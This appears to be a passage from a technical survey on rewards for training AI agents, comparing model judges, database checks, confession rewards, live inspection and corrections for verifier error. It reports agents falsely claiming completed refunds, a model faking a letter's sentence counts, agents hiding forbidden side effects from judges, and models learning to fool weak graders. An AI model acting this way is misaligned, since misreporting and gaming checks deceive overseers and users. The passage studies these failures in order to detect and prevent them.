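Agents are a harder case because they often repeat the same mistake. Sahu and Pandey's agent had no successful runs on the LinkedIn copy, so agreement between runs could not have identified a correct one. Its confidence was also misleading. On a copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the agent sometimes placed the correct order, kept going and placed another. A reward for confidence would have encouraged it to keep clicking, because when it should have stopped, it gave the stop command an average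 log-probability of −13.6 per token, or a probability of about one in 800,000. The averages for the correct clicks in two other tasks were −3.2 and −3.4.

Sahu and Pandey got better results from a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the screen and supplied the correct action for the agent to imitate. After training, the agent stopped in 97% of the new situations where it should have, up from 0%. That figure is partly circular because Claude also decided which situations to count. The LinkedIn result is more convincing because the database determined success. The trained agent completed 8 of 20 attempts, and the original agent completed none of 15.

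Self-grading has a similar weakness, because a model that misreads a page while acting may misread it again while grading. It may also favour its own work, as the models in the *WebVoyager* tests did.

### Rewarding an accurate report

An agent's account is more useful when a program can compare it with the world state. A language model can turn the airline agent's closing message into a short list of claims, such as the new date and the refund amount, which code can then compare with the database. The designer has to specify which facts the message must cover, or the agent could avoid every error by saying nothing.

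A simple reward of this kind is

R = S + 0.2 × H

Here S is 1 if the state check passes and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the message covers the required facts and they all match the database. In the eight failed runs above, the six honest messages now receive a reward of 0.2 and the two false ones receive 0. The advantages are +0.58 for the honest messages and −1.73 for the false ones, so training now reinforces the honest messages instead of the false ones.

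If one of the six honest runs had found another way to pay the refund, it would have received a reward of 1.2. Its advantage would have been +2.57, compared with −0.21 for an honest failure and −0.76 for a false claim. Training would then have mainly reinforced success, while still discouraging false claims more than honest failures.

When every run fails, rewarding accurate reports can also teach the agent to give up. GRPO reinforces the whole run, so an agent that gave up after one attempt and admitted it would become more likely to do both. Applying the accuracy reward only to the words of the report avoids this.

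### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model's confession separately from its answer. After the model answers, it receives an instruction to write the confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

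In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence, although the sentences were not those lengths. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be one in ten if the model broke instructions in 44% of cases, and four in ten if it broke them in 11%.

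A model also grades the confession, so the trained model might learn to deceive that grader. OpenAI tested this by using a weak, easily fooled model to score both the answers and the confessions. The weak model's scores for the answers went up, even though a stronger evaluator judged that the answers got worse. But the confessions became more honest, and by the end the trained model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one.

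That may not hold for every task. An airline agent can falsely claim to have issued a refund in one short sentence, and a judge that can't see the tool's error message has no evidence against the claim. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and ran only small experiments. Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has typed a note would not confess to leaving it out.

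Confessions also can't replace a check of the task. If developers withheld the task reward from runs in which the model confessed to a failure, the model would again have a reason to hide its failures. Developers can still use confessions to find bad rewards. If the model admits to a shortcut in a run that passed, the checker may have a fault.

### Evidence selected by the agent

*SmartSnap* lets the agent choose, but not alter, the evidence that it succeeded. When the agent finishes, it submits a message and a list of step numbers. A program copies the action and the environment's response from each of those steps and gives them to a judge.

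The agent can also take extra steps to produce better evidence. After installing a browser extension, for example, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar, which is better proof than a dialog box closing. An airline agent could open the payments page after requesting the refund. The agent still has access to the live environment, which gives it an advantage over a judge that reads an old record.

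The judge in the experiments was DeepSeek-R1, which read text outlines of the phone's screen. The agent earned 0.2 points for relevant evidence, even if that evidence proved that the task had failed, and another 0.8 for completing the task. The judge assessed the same evidence three times and had to accept it at least twice. Its instructions were to assume that anything missing from the evidence had not happened. The agent lost 1 point for badly formatted output, and a further penalty discouraged long lists of evidence, which might have overwhelmed the judge. By the end of training, agents submitted an average of about 1.5 steps as evidence.

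Cai and colleagues trained four models on 726 tasks and tested them on the 138 tasks of AndroidLab, a benchmark for phone agents:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on ordinary runs | Fine-tuned on runs with evidence | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
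| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

Much of the paper's headline gain of 26 percentage points came from fine-tuning, in which the models imitated runs by two larger models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning with the evidence-based reward added between 0.3 and 9.4 points, and 9.4 points is only 13 tasks. The main results don't include an agent trained with a judge that read whole records, so it isn't clear how much selecting the evidence contributed.

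Cai and colleagues used another language model, GLM4, to judge which test runs had succeeded, instead of AndroidLab's rule-based checks, which look for specific elements on the screen. The scores may therefore include false passes that those rules would have caught.

Side effects are especially hard to catch when the agent controls the evidence. The judge is instructed to assume that anything not shown did not happen, so an agent that submits no proof of the refund gets no credit for it. But the judge will also assume that a forbidden change did not happen if the agent leaves it out. An airline agent that also moved the return flight could submit the Wednesday booking and the refund, omit the return booking, and earn the full reward.

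## Giving the judge access to the world state

A judge that can look up the return booking doesn't depend on the agent to show it, and it can still read the conversation for information that isn't in the database. Using both sources should therefore reduce both false passes and false fails.

### The same agents trained with three rewards

Wang and colleagues tested this directly by training agents of three sizes on the generated applications of Agent World Model, each with three rewards. The first reward came from a language model that judged the record of the run. The second came from code that compared the database before and after the run, looked at the final answer, and returned pass or fail. The third came from a language model that read both the record and the code's report on the database.

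They then tested the agents on *τ²-bench* and two other benchmarks that played no part in the training. BFCLv3 measures how well a model calls functions, and MCP-Universe connects agents to real tools such as map and finance services. All scores are percentages, and in the four-attempt column one success is enough:

| Agent | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
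|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| | Judge alone | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| | Code alone | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| | Judge with database report | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| | Judge alone | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
| | Code alone | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| | Judge with database report | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
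| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| | Judge alone | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| | Code alone | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| | Judge with database report | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The combination has the best score everywhere, though for the 4B agent on MCP-Universe it ties with the judge alone. It is also the only reward that improved on the untrained model in all 12 comparisons. Training with the judge alone made the agent worse in three of them, and training with code alone made it worse in five.

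In Wang and colleagues' table, the judge alone is ahead of code alone in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the 14B agent, although they write that code alone does better. Code has a clear advantage only on BFCLv3, and only for the two smaller agents. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either is better by itself.

They attribute the weakness of code alone to imperfect environments, which can make the code fail runs that did the task correctly. A tool may save only part of an update or time out, or a request may succeed without changing anything, like the request to create a routine described earlier. A judge can recognize such cases from the record. Suppose 8 of 16 runs do the task, but the code marks four of them as failed because of a fault in the environment. Under GRPO, those four get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the runs that really failed, and training makes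 their correct actions less likely.

This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues support it with individual cases and don't report how many correct runs the code rejected. The combined reward also gave 0.1 for a partly completed task, whereas the code could only return 1 or 0. Even a reward of 0.1 can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 runs are partly complete and the rest get 0, each of the four has an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had fully succeeded. The code alone would give all 16 runs 0, so the group would provide no signal. Some of the gain over code alone may therefore come from partial credit.

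Most of the applications appear to contain bugs, and a judge would have fewer false fails to correct in well-tested software. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary by chance. The MCP-Universe percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, in which case the 8B agent trained with the combined reward would have solved one more task than the one trained with the judge alone. The combined reward's lead over the better of the other two rewards is more convincing on BFCLv3, at 5 to 9 points, and in single attempts on *τ²-bench*, at 4 to 8 points.

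Access to the database doesn't make a judge fully consistent either. Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 runs five times each, with the code's report available. The five verdicts were not unanimous in 9.2% of runs for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 23.7% for Qwen3.5. Using GPT-5 as the judge during training added only about $1.80 per step of up to 1,024 runs, or less than a fifth of a cent per run.

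### Training a judge to inspect the environment

In Agent World Model, the judge receives a report from code that a model wrote in advance for each task. When no such code exists, a judge can inspect the live environment. Two papers from October 2026 describe judges that do this. Both systems are named VeriCUA, but the papers come from different teams and address different problems.

*VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification* trains a judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Any violation means failure, and success requires every condition to be satisfied. If none is violated but some remain unresolved, a second model called the probe opens the live environment and looks for evidence. It can take up to 15 steps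 in each of two rounds and returns screenshots and an updated status for each condition it could settle.

The judge's choice of check greatly affects whether the probe can find an answer. One task required speaking notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge without special training, asked the probe to compare all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge asked the probe to look for one slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure. In another task, the agent had to disable Presenter Console. The trained judge told the probe which menu to open, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When a judge described only the condition, the probe searched for nine steps and never found the setting.

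During training, the judge gets a reward that depends on whether its verdict matches OSWorld's own checks and whether it used the probe:

| Verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let p be the chance that a verdict from the screenshots alone is correct, and q the chance that it is correct after an inspection. If the judge always reaches a verdict, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without inspection and q − 0.3 with it. Inspection therefore pays when

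q > 1.7p − 0.4

If an inspection would make the verdict 90% reliable, it is worth doing whenever a verdict based on the screenshots alone has less than about a 76% chance of being right. The judge is not given these probabilities, but the reward should train it to inspect doubtful runs and skip the inspection for clear ones.

*Learning Proactive Verification* compared several judges with the benchmarks' executable checks. ZeroGUI, in the first row, reads only the record:

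| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, 4B | 71.50% | 73.00% | 51.00% | 65.17% |
| VAGEN, 4B | 65.34% | 70.25% | 56.25% | 63.95% |
| VeriCUA without training, 4B | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| VeriCUA without training, Kimi-K2.6 | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| VeriCUA without training, GPT-5.4 | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
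| VeriCUA with training, 4B | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

*Learning Proactive Verification* concludes that a judge's strategy matters more than its size, because the three untrained versions all average 68% to 70%. But results vary widely by benchmark. On OSWorld, GPT-5.4 scored 8 points higher than the untrained 4B judge and almost as high as the trained one, but it did much worse on the phone tasks in MobileWorld. Training raised the 4B judge's score by 8.27 points on OSWorld, the only benchmark it trained on, compared with 4.00 on MobileWorld and 1.25 on WebArena-Verified.

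VAGEN is an earlier system in which a single model inspects the environment and gives the verdict. Its developers report much higher figures than the later comparison does, 84.7% to 92.9% on OSWorld. The two tests used different runs, and the later one limited VAGEN to a 4B model, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A judge also needs the skill to use its access. With the 4B model, VAGEN agreed with the checks slightly less often on average than ZeroGUI, which did not inspect the environment.

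Inspection clearly helped the trained judge. When the researchers prevented it from using the probe, its agreement on OSWorld fell from 82.00% to 74.09%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the judge had learned to leave doubtful runs undecided, and an undecided run counts as a disagreement. The probe can be small, since a 4B probe worked as well as a 35B one.

The gain for agents trained on these verdicts was modest. A 4B agent was trained on 206 OSWorld tasks with the trained judge as its reward, then tested on those tasks and 74 others. A task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The agent solved 43.93% before training and 47.14% afterwards, a gain of 3.21 points. With the untrained judge as the reward, it reached 45.71%, so training the judge added only 1.43 points, or four tasks. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on OSWorld's own checks, which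 would have shown how much the judge's mistakes lowered the agent's score.

This experiment also provides little evidence about live inspection, because the trained judge tried to use the probe in only 4.28% of the agent's training runs. The judge agreed with OSWorld's checks on 81.4% of the runs and wrongly rejected only 4.6% of the successes, so most of its errors must have been failed runs that it passed.

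### Finding out where the application keeps its data

A judge with full access can still look in the wrong place. *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration*, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, addresses this with a system that inspects the application before writing any checks. If the task is to save a note, the system first lists the app's folders, databases and tables to learn where notes are kept. It then derives the requirements from the user's instruction and, where possible, checks each essential requirement in two different places. It can read files, query databases or look at the screen.

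The system can use the agent's own statements to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a requirement is met. It needs one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement and two separate readings to reject one. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system abstains.

The paper compares this system with a judge that sees only the final screenshot and with checking code that a model wrote without first exploring the application. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. False passes are a share of failed runs:

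| Environment | False passes, screenshot judge | False passes, generated code | False passes, VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

The difference is largest on ScienceBoard, where the generated code often didn't fit the unfamiliar software. In an AndroidWorld example, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The screenshot judge and the generated code both passed the run, but VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's media storage.

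These figures count abstentions as fails, which adds false fails but no false passes. VeriCUA withheld a pass from 29% of successful runs on OSWorld and 40% on ScienceBoard, compared with 22% and 28% for the generated code. A trainer could leave undecided runs out of the GRPO group instead of giving them 0. That would avoid punishing successful runs, but it would also remove the penalty for leaving too little evidence for a verdict.

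Some of the apparent false passes were probably correct. The 13.9% rate on OSWorld represents 28 runs, and the paper attributes about 18 of them to errors in OSWorld's own checks. Relabelling those runs as successes would reduce the rate to 5–6%, though the other two methods might improve as well. The errors also affect the results in *Learning Proactive Verification*, which treats OSWorld's checks as correct.

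A further test on AndroidWorld measured how much access to stored data helps. When VeriCUA could use only the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and recognized 57.6% of the successes. When it could also use files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs and recognized 87.9% of the successes. In both cases, it wrongly passed 3 of the 41 failed runs. Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or on the app's stored data.

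Each inspection took about 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated code. Inspecting every run in a training step with 1,024 runs would take about 40 million tokens. The paper doesn't report training an agent on these verdicts, so the effect of the lower false-pass rate on an agent is untested.

### How an inspection can change what it inspects

Inspecting what the agent left behind can change it, and the inspection often uses the only copy. Opening an email marks it as read. Leaving a web form can discard text that the agent typed but never submitted, and closing a document may bring up a prompt to save it. If the probe clicks Save, an agent that forgot to save could pass.

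*Learning Proactive Verification* tells its probe only to observe, but the probe could still click the wrong thing. To protect the labels, the researchers record the result of OSWorld's checks before the probe starts. They can't rely on repeating the agent's run to get a fresh copy of the environment, because the same actions may lead to a different state, and two environments with identical screenshots may contain different unsaved work.

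The judge therefore gets only one attempt at each finished run during training, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare. Training instead compares the judge's reward on one run with its average reward across a batch of different runs. For the final tests, the researchers repeated the agents' actions but kept only runs that ended the same way six times. This excludes unstable environments, where inspection may be hardest.

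*Verification as Agentic Exploration* takes stronger precautions. On AndroidWorld, it saves a snapshot of the whole device after the run so that repeated inspections can start from the same state. Restoring the snapshot takes about 15 seconds. The system allows only commands on a fixed list of reading operations, and compares a digital fingerprint of the inspected data before and after. Even some reading commands have side effects. For instance, reading the phone's clipboard disturbs the screen, so the system does that last.

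Snapshots are practical for emulators and virtual machines, but a trainer can't take one of a real airline's website. A probe that opens pages there might extend a seat reservation or trigger a security check, so a read-only interface provided by the airline would be safer.

### Using disagreement to find faulty checks

A judge can also help without scoring any training runs. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test the checking code for computer tasks before training begins. For each task, one coding agent creates the starting state and a finished solution. Another agent, which can't see the first one's scripts, writes the checking code, which computes the reward. This code must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the solution.

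Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the task several times. The code scores each attempt from the environment's state, and a vision model scores it from the final screenshot and a checklist. The two can detect different mistakes. For example, if the code tests only a chart's values, the vision model may still detect missing axis labels.

The task qualifies if both average scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 and

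|r̄ − v̄| < δ

Here r̄ is the average score from the code, v̄ is the average from the vision model, and δ is the largest difference allowed. If both averages are 0, the pipeline discards the task as probably impossible. If the averages differ by more than δ, the pipeline returns the code for revision, and it discards the task if they still do after two revisions.

Comparing averages is a weaker test than comparing individual verdicts. If the code passes the first two of four attempts and the vision model passes the other two, both averages are 0.5, so the task qualifies even though their verdicts differed on every attempt. Comparing the scores attempt by attempt would reveal the disagreement without additional runs.

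Once a task qualifies, the code alone computes the training reward, which avoids the cost and inconsistency of calling a judge for every run. The final dataset has 32,112 tasks. After training on about a third of them, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, and a 397-billion-parameter model improved from 62.2% to 72.6%. The tasks are evidently useful, but Wang, Lu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on tasks that skipped the double scoring. After trial attempts, they removed 1,278 tasks that Claude either couldn't solve or solved too easily, but they don't say how many tasks the pipeline discarded because the code and the vision model disagreed.

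Disagreement between a judge and an existing benchmark can also expose errors in the benchmark. *Verification as Agentic Exploration* reports an audit of 814 recorded runs in which VeriCUA contradicted the benchmark's label on 81. A model from a different family, which was not given either verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of them and with the benchmark on 20. Its verdict on the other 10 was uncertain.

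### Gates on the essential facts

When code and a judge both score a training run, the designer has to decide whether one can outweigh the other. The hard gates that Shi and colleagues recommend for office documents offer one solution. Code can check the essential facts while a judge grades the rest, for instance with

R = S × (0.5 + 0.5 × J)

In the airline task, S is again 1 if the state check passes and 0 otherwise. J is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how clearly the agent explained the fare rules. A run that passes the state check gets at least 0.5, and a good explanation can raise this to 1.

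Suppose four runs all omit the refund, and the judge scores their explanations 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. With the gate, every reward is 0, so the group provides no training signal. If the reward were the average of S and J, the first run would have an advantage of +1.73, and training would reinforce a failed run because its explanation scored well.

The drawback of using the code as a gate is that one false fail removes the whole reward, whatever the judge finds in the record. Wang and colleagues instead let the judge overrule the code, which makes sense for generated applications with many bugs. In well-tested software, the judge has few errors to correct and may add some of its own, so a gate is probably the better choice.

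### When a model infers the database

All of these methods need an environment that stores the outcome. As described earlier, Chuang and colleagues replace the database with a proxy state that a language model infers. For each scenario, they specify the customer's goal, the initial facts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. When the agent calls a tool, one model writes the reply, using the initial facts and the current proxy state. Another model, the state tracker, then updates the state:

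sₖ = f(τₖ)

Here τₖ is the entire record up to the k-th tool call, and sₖ is the inferred state at that point. The tracker rereads the whole record each time so that an early mistake doesn't carry over into later states. A lookup should leave the state unchanged, and a call that writes data should change it only if the tool's reply indicates success.

If the goal was not reached, the judge also decides whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. According to a separate judge, the simulated tools invented information in 1.33% of conversations and the simulated customers in 0.67%. These rates rose when Chuang and colleagues removed facts from the scenarios, so the method depends on complete descriptions.

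The researchers used 157 scenarios to train a 30-billion-parameter model and 51 to test it. The model learned by imitating runs that the judge had passed. Imitating its own successful runs raised its success rate from 65.64% to 67.11%, and imitating GPT-5's raised it to 77.34%. They used the same judging method to select the training runs and measure the result, so some of the improvement could reflect behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts.

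Chuang and colleagues call this kind of reward verifiable, meaning that people can audit the comparison between the proxy state and the scenario. They distinguish this from a deterministic check of the truth. The proxy state is still arguably ground truth within the simulation, because the simulated tools use it to write their replies and no database exists that could contradict it. Similarly, a refund in *τ-bench* is only a row in an invented airline's database.

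Unlike a database row, which stays the same however anyone later describes it, the proxy state depends on how a model reads the record. Suppose the refund tool replies that it has "received the request", and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. A database would show whether a refund exists, but the state tracker can only infer this from the wording. The judge's high agreement with human experts doesn't remove this problem. The experts had no stored state to consult either, so their agreement shows only that the judge interprets a conversation much as an expert would. An inferred state is therefore a structured judgment of the record, and calling it ground truth would hide its main weakness.

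Wang and colleagues found that agents also trained better with real databases. For comparison, they trained agents on the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 simulate the environment's responses. The agents trained in the coded applications did better in all 12 comparisons across the three benchmarks and three model sizes. The 8B agent scored 65.94% on BFCLv3 after training in the coded applications and 52.53% after training with the simulator. In single attempts on *τ²-bench*, it scored 33.45% and 31.30%, respectively. Their simulator differed from the one Chuang and colleagues built, so a more careful design might narrow the gap.

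## What wrong rewards do to the trained agent

Every reward described so far is sometimes wrong, whether it comes from code, a judge or both. A simple model of these errors needs only two numbers. The false-fail rate, e+, is the share of successful runs that get no reward, and the false-pass rate, e−, is the share of failed runs that get one. If the true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

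average observed reward = e− + D × true reward, where D = 1 − e+ − e−

The checker rewards a failed run with probability e− and a successful run with probability 1 − e+. The difference, D = (1 − e+) − e−, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that rewards failed and successful runs equally often.

Suppose e+ is 0.10 and e− is 0.20, so D is 0.70, and the agent succeeds in 10% of its runs. Out of 1,000 runs, the checker rewards 90 of the 100 successes and 180 of the 900 failures, so two thirds of the 270 rewarded runs are failures. If the agent succeeded half the time, the same checker would reward 450 successes and 100 failures, and only 18% of the rewards would be wrong.

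A wrong reward can have a large effect on a single update. In the earlier example of a GRPO group with two successes and six failures, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the checker wrongly passes one of the failures, the group has three rewards instead of two, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. The failed run then gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484, or +1.29, the same as each real success. If the checker instead wrongly fails one of the successes, that run gets −0.38 and the other success gets +2.65. The group then provides less information, but the update still reinforces only a run that did the task.

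When all eight runs fail, correct rewards provide no training signal, but if exactly one is wrongly passed, that run gets an advantage of +2.65. With e− at 0.20, the chance that at least one of the eight is wrongly rewarded is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − e−) / D

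In the example, a pass becomes 0.8 / 0.7 = 8/7 and a fail becomes −0.2 / 0.7 = −2/7. Successful runs then average 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1, and failed runs average 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0. The corrected rewards are right on average, but the correction doesn't identify which runs the checker misjudged, so a failed run that the checker passed still gets 8/7.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this correction to train agents that operate desktop computers. Their judge, a small vision-language model, saw only the task and the final screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks, set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system, and trained with PPO on the rest, along with tasks from other collections. They trained either one agent for all three systems or a separate agent for each:

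| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, uncorrected rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, uncorrected rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction added an average of 5.1 percentage points with separate agents, the paper's headline figure, but only 1.6 with one agent for all systems. Sumyk and Kosovan also conclude that uncorrected rewards slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, but in their table those rewards raised it by 10.2 and 13.5 points. The table gives a single success rate for each kind of training, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between corrected and uncorrected rewards is due to chance.

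The gain was small on OSWorld, which runs on Linux, even though the judge was unreliable there. The judge's reported results imply that it rejected about half of the successes and passed a quarter of the failures, for a D of about 0.23. Dividing by such a small number makes the reward 3.3 for a pass and −1.1 for a fail, and magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

### Why the correction cancels under GRPO

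The corrected reward is the observed reward multiplied by 1/D and shifted by −e−/D. If all runs in a GRPO group share the same error rates, the shift changes every reward and the group mean by the same amount, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor 1/D multiplies both the remaining difference and the standard deviation, so it disappears when GRPO divides one by the other:

A = [(R − group mean) / D] / [standard deviation / D] = (R − group mean) / standard deviation

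In the group with one false pass, the corrected rewards are 8/7 for three runs and −2/7 for five. Their mean is 0.25, which happens to equal the true success rate of two in eight. But the correction also raises the standard deviation from 0.484 to 0.692, so the falsely passed run's advantage is still (8/7 − 0.25) / 0.692 = +1.29.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived the same correction for mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They noticed this problem, so they don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Their "backward" method compares each corrected reward with the average of the other runs. Here too e− drops out, leaving only the division by D, which makes the updates larger.

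Larger updates can matter because training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Errors shrink the useful part of the reward but leave the penalty unchanged, so the model may stop improving too soon. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses this effect, also adjusts for how errors change the standard deviation, and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. A developer might get some of this benefit by weakening the penalty or raising the learning rate.

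The "forward" method from Cai and colleagues needs only the false-fail rate, e+. It multiplies the update for each run by e+ if the check passed the run and by e+ − 1 if the check failed it, without comparing the runs in a group. With the error rates above, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. Runs that truly succeeded have an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and runs that truly failed have an average weight of 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, or −D. The model therefore learns by moving away from failures, and it gets a signal even from a group in which every run fails.

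One test used a false-pass rate of 0.20 and a false-fail rate of 0.05 or 0.45, depending on how the answer was formatted. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. With the backward and forward methods, it reached 31.2% and 31.9%. These are large gains, but both methods also change how GRPO scales its advantages. Without a comparison that makes only that change, the results don't show how much of the gain came from correcting for the error rates.

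The cancellation also makes the results from Sumyk and Kosovan harder to interpret. PPO doesn't compare runs in groups, so the correction can have some effect. But each separate agent had only one pair of error rates, so the correction shifted and rescaled all its rewards in the same way. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes don't alter the average direction of learning. The gain may come from larger rewards, or from discounting rewards by run length, which makes the new penalty for a failure smaller in longer runs. For the single agent, error rates differed between systems, so the correction didn't adjust all rewards in the same way, yet the gain was smaller.

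Under GRPO, a correction can change the advantages only if error rates differ between runs in the same group. Suppose a judge passes 40% of the failed runs that end on a confirmation page and 10% of other failed runs. Training will then favour ending on a confirmation page, and subtracting one average rate from every reward won't change that. Subtracting a separate rate for each kind of run would bring the average reward for both kinds of failed run to 0. However, the developer would first have to know that the judge's error rate is higher for runs ending on confirmation pages, and would need enough labelled runs to measure both rates.

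The formula is also useful for monitoring. If the checker with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 passes 27% of runs, the estimated true success rate is (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 10%.

### How much random error training can tolerate

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the run succeeded, and systematic if it also depends on something else in the run, such as the format or a particular phrase.

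Random errors favour no particular wrong behaviour. One failed run may get an undeserved reward for a useless click and the next for a wrong date, and over many updates these effects largely cancel, leaving the gap D. Learning should therefore continue more slowly while D is positive, stop when it is zero, and reverse when it is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts this pattern, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's experiments on code generation confirmed it. At the same D, false passes did somewhat more damage than false fails. With D at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

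Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to rewards based on unit tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, then evaluated it on 90 other problems with the correct tests. In their main experiment, the training program sometimes reversed every test result in a group, turning passes into fails and fails into passes. With 5% to 20% of groups reversed, the final score (roughly the share of tests passed) stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with correct rewards. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, of up to 2.9 points at 20%.

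Reversing all the rewards in a group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability p, an advantage of A becomes (1 − p) × A − p × A on average, or (1 − 2p) × A. At p = 30%, the average keeps the correct sign but is only 40% of its normal size, and at 50% it is zero.

Errors that struck some runs in a group and not others did more damage at the same rate. With 10% errors, the best scores during training were:

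| What the program reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for every run in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of an individual run | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Individual test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Many of these figures come from only one or two training runs, but the pattern is plausible. If every run in a group fails, reversing all their rewards makes every run pass, and the advantages remain zero. Reversing only one reward gives that failed run a large advantage. Real judges' errors are more likely to affect individual runs, so the tolerance for reversed groups is probably the wrong figure to rely on.

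Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. Training with either judge improved the model, which scored 0.487 before training, 0.704 after training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and 0.871 after training with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

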